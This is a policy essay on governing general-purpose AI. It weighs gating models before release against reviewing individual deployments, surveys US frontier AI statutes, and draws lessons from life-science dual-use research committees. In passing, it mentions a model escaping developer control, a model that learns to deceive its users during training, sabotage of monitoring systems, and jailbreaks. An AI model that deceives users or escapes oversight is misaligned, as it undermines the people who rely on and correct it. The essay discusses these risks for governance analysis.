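# Reviewing uses or gating models: what life-science dual-use committees show about governing general-purpose AI

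## What are model-level gating and use-specific review?

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies build into many different products. There are two broad ways to try to prevent such a model from causing serious harm. Model-level gating is a set of conditions that a model must meet before anyone trains it further, releases it or uses it at all, whatever the purpose. Use-specific review is a judgement, made before or during a deployment, about whether that deployment may go ahead and on what terms. A deployment here means one model used for a particular purpose by a particular operator, with specific tools, data and users.

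For years, life-science committees at research institutions and in government have reviewed proposals for individual biology projects. They ask whether the results could help someone do serious harm, and they decide what precautions the scientists should take. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are mostly governed differently, and the American laws written for them apply to the model and its developer. Whether AI could borrow the biologists' method depends first on what each approach applies to. Following one model from its training to the people who use it helps show the difference.

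### From training run to user

*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), divides the AI business into seven groups of actors: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, the platforms that support them, and end users. A government could tell any of them to refuse something. For a single model, somebody could say no at roughly the following points.

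Before training, a chip maker can decline to sell chips, a cloud provider can decline to rent out computers, and the developer can decide not to start. At that stage, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Training produces the model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer then tests the model, and its staff may start using it, for instance to write code, before customers know it exists. So the developer may decide on internal use, usually without outside involvement, well before it decides on release.

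A developer can release a model in several ways. It can put the model in its own chat app, or offer a programming interface (an API) through which other companies' software uses the model while it runs on the developer's machines. In both cases, the developer can still turn away a customer, withhold a feature or close an account. It can also publish the model's weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download the model and run it without the developer's involvement, so the developer no longer has these controls.

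An organisation that builds on a model usually adds components such as instructions, private data and tools. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points to OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, platforms that connect a model to a computer so that it can operate the machine. These platforms are not frontier models, and Sexton warns that rules on models will not cover them even though they carry their own risks. The operator, who runs the finished product, decides whether to launch it and who may log in. When a user then types a request, software can still block the request or the answer.

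Suppose three customers want the same model. A hospital wants to use it through the API to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters, for staff who log in under their own names. A virology laboratory wants help planning experiments on how a respiratory virus attaches to human cells, and intends to connect the model to software that designs genetic sequences. An anonymous subscriber pays the monthly fee for the chat app and gives an email address, but isn't asked for a purpose and doesn't state one. The weights are identical in all three cases, but the dangers differ. A mistake at the hospital might end up in a patient's prescription, while a mistake at the laboratory might produce a virus that spreads more easily. The provider can't judge the danger in the subscriber's case because it doesn't know what the model will be used for.

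### Gates on the model

Model-level gating applies one decision to all three customers. Its crudest form is the compute threshold, which applies rules to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Sexton likens this count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A developer can calculate it in advance, which is an advantage in a legal test, but it measures the effort that went into training and is only a proxy for the model's ability.

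Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, gives two reasons why training compute is becoming a worse proxy. Developers can derive a small model from a large one, for example by distillation (training the small one on the large one's outputs), and keep much of the behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, and the training count leaves this out. As a result, two equally capable models can fall under different rules. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. No model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) when the Biden administration picked that figure in 2023. Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI, whose projections Maldonado cites, expects more than 200 notable models above it by 2030.

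A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For example, the threshold might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Such a threshold is much closer to what people fear, but it is also harder to apply. Somebody has to design the tests, run them and judge the results, and a negative result shows only that those particular tests did not bring out the ability. Large developers have written such thresholds for themselves.

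Under staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to the public later or never. Sexton reports that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let only selected companies and organisations use their latest models, which were unusually good at attacking and defending computer systems, so that these users could patch security holes sooner. Staged release isn't quite pure model-level gating, because the developer has to choose the early users, but the developer can choose them based on who they are without reviewing each planned use.

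Licensing is the strictest form, in which a developer needs an authority's approval before it may release a model. No American statute requires this for AI models in general. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act, would do so.

Any of these forms can end in conditional approval. For example, an authority could approve a model on condition that it refuses detailed questions about pathogens. This would hardly affect the hospital, but the virology laboratory would lose much of what it was paying for, as would the subscriber if they were a biology student. Curl and Rozenshtein count this among the recurring trade-offs of AI policy, since rules are blunter the further upstream they apply.

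### Review of a use

Under use-specific review, the hospital and the laboratory would each have to describe a project. A reviewer would want to know what the model is for, what it can access, who will use it and who checks its output. The reviewer might approve the hospital's project on condition that a doctor signs every letter. The reviewer might let the laboratory use the model to read papers and analyse data, either without the sequence-design software or with it and every session logged. If the laboratory later wanted to connect the model to robotic equipment, the earlier approval would not cover that, because it would be a different deployment.

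The subscriber fits badly into this scheme because there is no project to describe. A reviewer could require every subscriber to describe one, or could treat the developer's whole chat app as a single deployment with an enormous number of users and no common purpose. The second kind of review would look much like a gate on the model.

Several other instruments also govern uses and are easily confused with review. One is the general rule, in which a legislature decides about a whole class of uses in advance. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on topics ranging from deepfakes to biased decision systems. Massachusetts, for instance, restricts how the police use facial recognition. Sexton cites the federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent. Under a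 general rule, the hospital's lawyers would decide for themselves whether the discharge letters comply, and nobody would review the project before it began unless the rule required it.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a wrong dose in a letter injures a patient, the patient can sue, and a court decides who pays. The prospect of a lawsuit may well make the hospital careful beforehand, but no one has told it whether it may proceed. Curl and Rozenshtein put the choice between preventing harm and responding to it first among their design factors.

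A filter on single requests is software that checks a user's request, or the model's answer, and blocks what looks dangerous. It acts in advance and within moments, but it usually has no information about the project behind the request. The laboratory and the subscriber might type the same question about how a virus binds to a cell, and a filter that has only the text must treat them alike. It can also miss a dangerous project that someone has broken up into innocent-looking questions. A reviewer who has read the project plan is better placed to tell the two users apart and to recognize the dangerous project, but the review takes far longer.

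Regulation can also target the company instead of a single model or use. This approach, called entity-based regulation, places duties on a company because of what it is and does.

### What the law now attaches to the model

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and they share their central definitions almost word for word. California's came first. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, a "foundation model" is one that a developer has trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and that people can adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks. That is a general-purpose model under another name. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. New York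 State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same test. (The European Union's AI Act starts from a figure ten times lower.)

All three laws put their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The revenue test applies to companies, so these laws are not purely about models.

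Under the statutes, a developer deploys a model by making it available to third parties, other than those whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. When the developer in the example opens its API and its app, it deploys the model once, and that one deployment covers the hospital, the laboratory and the subscriber. A reviewer of uses would count at least three deployments. Use inside the company does not count as deployment, although large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from such use.

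"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The hospital's wrong dose falls far short of this definition.

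The laws mostly require developers to document and disclose what they do. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them and decides on release. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours in all three states if someone's life is in imminent danger. No later than the release of each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. That list is about as close as these laws come to addressing how a hospital or laboratory uses a model.

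| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership statement on file with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
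| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| State approval before release | No | No | No |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still showed the January 2027 start date in November. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports. The Illinois audit is the main departure from the common pattern, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but does not license the model.

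Under the New York law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what the model can do. The obligation on developers to follow their own frameworks is a stronger constraint. If a company's framework rules out release above a certain threshold and the company releases anyway, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These laws therefore contain a kind of gate, but the developer sets the threshold.

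Otherwise the statutes require disclosure rather than approval. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that California's law also does not make developers liable for what others do with a model.

Federal law is less extensive. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to their strongest models for 30 days before release; an earlier outline had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the law firm Wiley's alert, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), quotes the order's statement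 that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes an order to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, which the government withdrew about three weeks later. Four members of Congress wrote to ask what legal authority the department had relied on and how a company could get access restored (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). In the same period, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and launched it broadly only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress regards this as de facto government approval, and it is hard to disagree, though no statute sets out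 the grounds on which officials may refuse it.

In August, a group of senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models needs a statutory framework. As of early December, three pending federal proposals, including the MONITOR Act, would have given the government power to block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

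## Why do some argue for regulating uses rather than models?

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, proposes leaving models alone and regulating deployments in tiers according to risk. Ordinary chat, drafting and summarizing would carry light requirements, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. A system that helps decide who gets a job interview, a benefit or a loan would need a written risk assessment, human oversight and a record of the model behind it. Systems that support clinical decisions or run critical infrastructure would need testing for that specific use before launch, monitoring afterwards and sometimes official authorization. Only licensed facilities and verified operators could run systems in the top tier, which covers dangerous dual-use functions such as faking a person's voiceprint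 to get past a security check.

Enforcement would take place where software reaches customers and money changes hands: at app stores, cloud and AI platforms, payment systems and insurers. A regulator can find and fine these companies, but it has no such control over a model file on somebody's laptop. However, the AI platform is often run by the model's own developer, so a company that the proposal spares from regulation as a developer would still have to police its customers.

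Other writers reach the same conclusion by different routes. Between them they rely on five premises, some much better than others.

### Harm and context

The best-known argument comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In one of its examples, a criminal asks a model for an email that warns an employee about a project deadline and asks her to open an attachment. The email is harmless in itself, and the model never sees the malicious attachment. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think biology is similar, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general. A model that could never help a bioterrorist would therefore be useless to bioengineers.

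They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, those defences include email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They would still have experts attack models in tests, but as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do rather than to find out whether a model can be misused, since they think it always can. They also think an account is easier to judge than a single request, because an investigator can review hundreds of queries and may already know of an actual attack.

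Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare experienced drivers taking heavy pickup trucks slowly down a city street with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 miles an hour. The teenagers are more dangerous even though the trucks are more powerful. Their remedy is less use-based than the analogy, because it in effect labels the model. Developers would disclose what data they trained it on, and a rating body would judge which fields it suits. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), a test before release would also have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that nobody has built yet. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw on their experience building a team of AI agents to value companies. They regard hard guarantees from the technology as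 practically impossible and want legislation and company self-monitoring to govern its use instead.

These arguments are persuasive about misuse, the main subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Even there, they allow exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because such images are harmful however they are used. The premise is weakest where the fault lies in the model itself. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a British argument from 2026, gives the examples of a model that starts sexual conversations with children and one that escapes human control. A school that buys the product can't repair either fault. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point about deception in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). If a model learns to deceive during training, its users will rarely be able to tell, and they may be the ones it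 deceives.

The phishing example is also dated, because it assumes a model that writes an email and has no other context. An agent that also builds the web page and sends the message has much more context, although a careful criminal can still split the work between several accounts. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) responded to the original essay by arguing more modestly that some safety measures make sense on the model and others on the finished system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. That seems right, and it leaves room for regulating both models and uses.

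### Copies

Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once they are released, and thieves or foreign competitors can spread similar abilities even if a developer publishes nothing. The IEEE Spectrum proposal therefore treats controls on models as mostly symbolic, since they burden honest companies while reckless ones avoid them.

Narayanan and Kapoor now rely mostly on this premise. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, made resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, their main answer to catastrophic risk. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they argue that nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no such bottleneck, and they put the gap between the best models and publicly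 available ones at a few months at most. A government that wanted to hold back dangerous abilities for longer would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, then perhaps restrict API access too. They would rather spend the effort on screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding security holes in hospitals, schools and power grids, because those defences help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

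They concede that limits on access might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they expect a policy that relies mainly on holding models back to fail suddenly, for instance when a technical breakthrough makes capable models cheap to train. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the related worry that gated releases and export controls will concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money away from repairing vulnerable systems.

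A few months can still be valuable. The selected companies that received the strongest cyber models early in 2026 were supposed to use the time to patch their software. The strongest models are also the ones that have not yet spread, so their developers can still control them.

The premise also supports use-based regulation less strongly than its supporters suppose. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home needs no app store, cloud account or insurer, and won't apply to a committee. If copying defeats gating, it also defeats much of the downstream enforcement. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future where models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. Strict rules on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They too recommend heavy investment in resilience.

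### Who does the paperwork

The third premise is that gating a model is unfair as well as inefficient, because it burdens hospitals and students in order to stop a few criminals. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers and has no separate code for how hammers are made. The firm adds that rules on development make it harder for small companies to build models and don't change a fraudster's liability. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), warns that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams will make them.

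Critics reply that a regulator of uses has far more people to check, because there are few frontier developers and millions of users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in 2024 that regulating uses would mean detailed interference and paperwork for everybody, with "universal surveillance" as the natural end result. Regulating the laboratory instead, critics argue, would leave everyone else free. Dean Ball quoted and answered Mowshowitz in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. He agreed that rules for every anticipated use of AI are a mistake, and gave the example of the European Union's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work or in school. The ban stops a phone from guessing a pupil's mood from her face, which a teacher may lawfully do. Ball preferred what he called conduct-level regulation, under which fraud is illegal whatever tool is used, and legislators update old laws only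 where they fall short. Sam Hammond, whose remarks had started the exchange, apparently replied beneath the post that this criticism of Europe had been his point all along.

A Texas bill shows how the paperwork can grow. HB 1709, which legislators considered seriously until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The requirement covered any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans, insurance or health care. The bill defined "decision" broadly enough to include small steps toward a final decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Using a chatbot to draft the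 job description might also have required one.

That criticism of HB 1709 is fair, but much of the problem came from one definition, and a narrower law could avoid it. The IEEE Spectrum tiers place almost no requirements on ordinary chat. The surveillance objection is harder to answer, because conversations aren't labeled by tier. If an anonymous subscriber moves from homework to virology, a person or program has to be monitoring the conversation to notice when the stricter duties begin.

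Ritchie argues that regulating models is less of a burden than regulating uses. If a government wants models to resist jailbreaks, the tricks users rely on to get around safeguards, it can ask the developers once or ask the businesses between developers and users thousands of times. Those businesses have neither the expertise nor the means to comply. Ritchie would still keep rules on use, just as Britain regulates how people drive and also requires cars to have seatbelts.

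### Regulators who know their fields

A hospital that adopts a model already answers to health regulators. *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation*, an article from Tech Policy Press, gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Congress passed it long before hospitals used AI widely, yet it governs how AI tools handle patient data because its rules apply to the data, whatever software handles it. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. Regulating uses has also been British policy. Ritchie quotes a minister, Baroness Lloyd, on regulating AI "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors".

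This argument is strong for the hospital, because a health regulator knows far better than an AI developer what a wrong dose can do. But the anonymous subscriber belongs to no sector. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* objects that some abilities of a general-purpose model fall outside every existing regulator's remit. It calls for a central regulator with duties that grow with a model's capabilities. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, also call for a new expert agency. They compare the present arrangement to software that programmers have patched too often. They argue that each time the government stretches a law written for another industry to cover a new technology, it adds to a "regulatory debt" that makes the next problem harder to fix.

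Specialists may also each see only their own part of the problem. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, imagines fraud officials, biosecurity experts and trade unions all demanding restrictions on the same model, with nobody able to weigh one group's harm against another's benefit. A regulator that assesses one product at a time can also miss harm that builds up across many of them. Leicht compares this to smartphones and teenagers' mental health. If phones caused the decline, no single product release was responsible. A company's internal use of its own unreleased model may also not come before any sector regulator.

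### Speech law

The last premise is specific to the United States. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it, and the department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and according to an account in Lawfare, a district court held that the paper and the code were speech under the First Amendment and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction the government imposes before anyone has spoken. Supporters of use-based regulation infer that requiring a licence to publish a model would also be unconstitutional, while a law against fraud would not.

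The inference is uncertain because the court was considering source code, which people write and read. Weights are a very long list of numbers that nobody can read as text, so a court might well treat them differently. Another essay in Lawfare distinguishes between a system's inputs, outputs, algorithms and weights, and warns that laws that ignore such distinctions may fail on free-speech grounds. It is also unsettled whether outputs are protected. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many of them are, but reports that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to say so, and that the parties then settled.

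Laws aimed at uses have run into the same objection. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which places duties on developers of systems that help make decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. xAI argued that an AI model is itself a form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case, though on equal-protection grounds. Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, has been asking which cases would best establish that the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI are all protected expression. If courts accept that, the premise that AI is expression no longer favours use-based regulation over licences, although a general ban on fraud would survive, only because it isn't a rule about AI.

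### Regulating the company

In a July 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that work at the frontier of AI, rather than targeting particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold would exempt start-ups and need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

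Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers and argue that AI developers are more like banks. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, which works because development is slow and a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of banking law covers the institution itself. At an AI company, a spy might steal an important algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model. The company might also own a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it, and the danger might come from using them together. Rules applied to one model at a time, or to customers' uses, would miss all of these risks.

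The approach also avoids some awkward definitions. If a law requires disclosure with each new model, lawyers must decide whether a small adjustment makes a model new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. Its proponents add that a law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

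Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the objection that a company could split itself up to stay below the threshold by noting that banking and labour law already deal with this kind of evasion. They deliberately leave the duties open, from simple transparency to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants, and they accept that some rules on uses may still be necessary. The American state laws partly adopt this approach by adding a revenue test to the compute threshold, a kind of mixture that Ball and Ramakrishnan had already described as a sensible intermediate step. But regulating the company doesn't by itself settle whether the virology laboratory may connect a model to its sequence-design software.

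### A rule is not a reviewer

Regulating uses can mean setting a general rule, which leaves people to judge their own deployments, or requiring a review, which does not. Nearly everyone in this debate treats the two as one thing. Most of the proposals above are general rules. In *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng praises a federal ban on fake product reviews because it targets the abuse and leaves model makers alone. Under that ban, no official approves a shop's marketing plans in advance. Under HB 1709, companies would have written their own assessments. Only the upper tiers of the IEEE Spectrum proposal, which include authorizations and licensed facilities, come close to having a reviewer.

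Reviewing uses strengthens the premise about context, since the reviewer has the laboratory's actual plan. It also greatly weakens Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint that legislators can't foresee what people will do with AI, because the reviewer can wait until somebody proposes a use. But it makes speech law more of a problem. A scientist who needs permission before using a model to analyse data or write a paper is in a position rather like Bernstein's.

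The paperwork objection also becomes more serious. A speed limit does some good even if the police stop only a few drivers, but review before use works only if people submit their projects or someone makes them. A government can reduce the paperwork by exempting most uses, but then someone has to decide which projects are exempt before any reviewer has seen them, and that may well be the person who wants to carry out the project.

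## How does a life-science dual-use committee review a project?

In the United States, the scientist who runs a biology project has usually taken the first step in deciding whether a committee reviews it, by checking the work against a short list and sending the committee the result. This system developed over fifty years, and several of its parts were added after public alarm.

### From engineered genes to bird flu

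In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some worried about what might escape from the laboratory, and in 1974 they asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in 1976 that relied on local committees. These became the institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), which still review the safety of work with engineered genetic material. An IBC is mainly concerned with accidents, so it checks how well the laboratory can contain an organism and whether the staff are properly trained.

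Deliberate misuse became a separate concern later. In 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible, and wanted IBCs to do the first review. The government also created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises on dual-use questions when officials ask.

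Formal rules came eight years later, after a scare over bird flu. According to a National Academies timeline, NSABB reviewed two unpublished manuscripts on NIH-funded experiments that had made the H5N1 virus spread more easily among mammals. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary halt to laboratory work on the virus, which they expected to last 60 days but which lasted a year. According to *Dual Use Research of Concern and Bird Flu*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the halt prompted the first federal policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC). DURC is life-science research whose results someone could misapply, with little change, to cause serious harm.

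The United States Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) required federal agencies to regularly review the research they funded or conducted. A second policy, published in September 2014 and in force a year later, gave universities and other institutions a role in the review, on the grounds that they know best what happens in their laboratories.

In 2014 the government also stopped paying for some gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. During the pause, the White House science office weighed the risks and benefits of such work, and in January 2017 it issued guidance for another kind of review (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The health department's version, P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight), followed that year. In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC and P3CO rules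 into one policy, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the merged policy vastly expanded the number of agents and experiments that needed review. Another policy replaced the merged one in July 2026. The 2014 DURC procedure, which institutions followed for most of a decade, remains the clearest model of how a local committee works.

### The university's review

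The United States Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) applied to any American institution that received federal money for life-science research and worked with at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins. The list included the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, the Ebola virus, botulinum toxin, highly pathogenic avian influenza and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus.

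Suppose that a virologist at such a university wants to study how highly pathogenic avian influenza spreads between mammals. Because the virus is on the list, she has to notify the committee. She also has to state whether she can reasonably expect the work to have any of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine without a medical or agricultural reason
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
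- making it hardier or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating a listed agent that has died out or that people have eradicated

NIH's *Dual-Use Screening Survey* (2021) turns these effects into yes-or-no questions for the agency's own scientists. Everyone who registers biological research answers them, whatever the organism. They then answer whether someone could readily use the data or product to harm the public, and sign the form.

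An early draft of the 2014 policy left it to the committee to assess whether a project could produce any of the seven effects. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that nine of the 14 comments on this point supported having the researcher assess this too. Two institutions that already worked this way said it improved compliance and showed them who needed training. Four comments objected that the judgement was subjective and that researchers lacked the expertise for it. The objection has some force, and the researcher also has an obvious interest in answering no. The final policy addresses this by having the committee check every answer.

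The committee is called an institutional review entity (IRE). It has at least five members, who together must understand the institution's research, federal policy, and the risks of both accidents and misuse. A university can create a new body, enlarge its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) or use an outside committee, including a commercial one. Temple University's *DURC Policy* (2023), for instance, provides for five IBC members or appointed consultants. Members who are involved in the project or have a direct financial interest in it may take part in the review only to answer questions.

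The IRE confirms that the virus is on the list and then decides for itself whether any of the seven effects apply. If none do, the review ends and the funder is not notified. Small differences between projects can change how far they go in the process. In NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2014), a set of case studies, two teams run the same study of the immune response to a bacterium, except that one uses a weakened strain. The policy exempts such strains, so only the other team has to go to the committee, which finds none of the seven effects.

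The review of the virologist's project might end at the same point. If she only compares how unaltered natural strains spread, the IRE may well find that none of the effects applies. But if she expects that part of the work could produce a virus that spreads more easily among mammals, at least one effect applies, and the IRE has to decide whether the project is DURC.

Up to now the committee has worked mostly from lists, but this decision takes judgement. The members must ask whether the results could be "directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences". A project may have a listed effect and still not meet this test. In another of the NIH cases, a drug company develops new antibiotics against tularemia, a bacterial disease, and its tests may produce bacteria that resist existing drugs. The committee decides that this isn't DURC, because other treatments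 would probably still work and the company will destroy the resistant bacteria without studying them further. It asks the researcher to come back if she ever wants to publish a description of the bacteria.

The members would consider how much the virologist's findings would help somebody with bad intentions, how serious an outbreak could be, and whether vaccines and drugs would still protect people. They would probably call her project DURC, a label that brings precautions but is not in itself a ban. She can appeal within the university, and the funding agency can disagree with the committee whether or not it calls the project DURC.

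The IRE next weighs the expected benefits against the risks and works with the virologist on a risk mitigation plan. *A Case Study Approach to the Institutional DURC Oversight Policy* (2015), a training exercise from NIH and the health department's emergency preparedness office (HHS ASPR), gives an example. A fictional Dr. Jameson must report the results of one stage before he starts the next, train his staff on the sensitive parts of the work, and let his funder read the manuscript before he publishes. The virologist's plan might contain the same terms and name the high-containment rooms in which she may work. If the committee thinks the only adequate precaution is to abandon the work or keep it unpublished, it can ask the funding agency for advice.

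| Task | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report any project with a listed agent and a listed effect, whether or not it is DURC | University | 30 days after the IRE's review |
| Submit a draft mitigation plan | University | 90 days after the DURC decision |
| Give a first response to the draft | Funding agency | 30 days after receiving it |
| Settle the final plan | Funding agency | 60 days after receiving the draft |
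| Review the plan again | IRE | At least once a year |
| Report a change in the plan or in the project's DURC status | University | 30 days |

If everyone uses all the time allowed, about five months pass between the DURC decision and an approved plan. The virologist can't start the DURC part of her project until then, but she can work on the rest.

The yearly review covers only projects that already have a plan. For all the others, the committee depends on the researcher to return when something changes. Dr. Jameson begins with a weakened strain that the policy doesn't cover and switches after nine months to a virulent one that it does. He first doubts that any of his work is DURC, then wrongly assumes that it must be because the virulent bacterium is on the list. Only the committee's review settles the question, and it clears him. A year later he thinks of an experiment that turns out to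 be DURC. The procedure works because he goes back to the committee each time his work changes.

### A federal review before the money

The university's committee can review a project late. The government had considered having universities review proposals before they applied for grants, but eight commenters pointed out that funders reject many proposals and that much of the reviewing would therefore be wasted. The final policy required only that the review take place before the research began. By then the virologist may already have a grant, which makes it harder to tell her that nobody should do the work.

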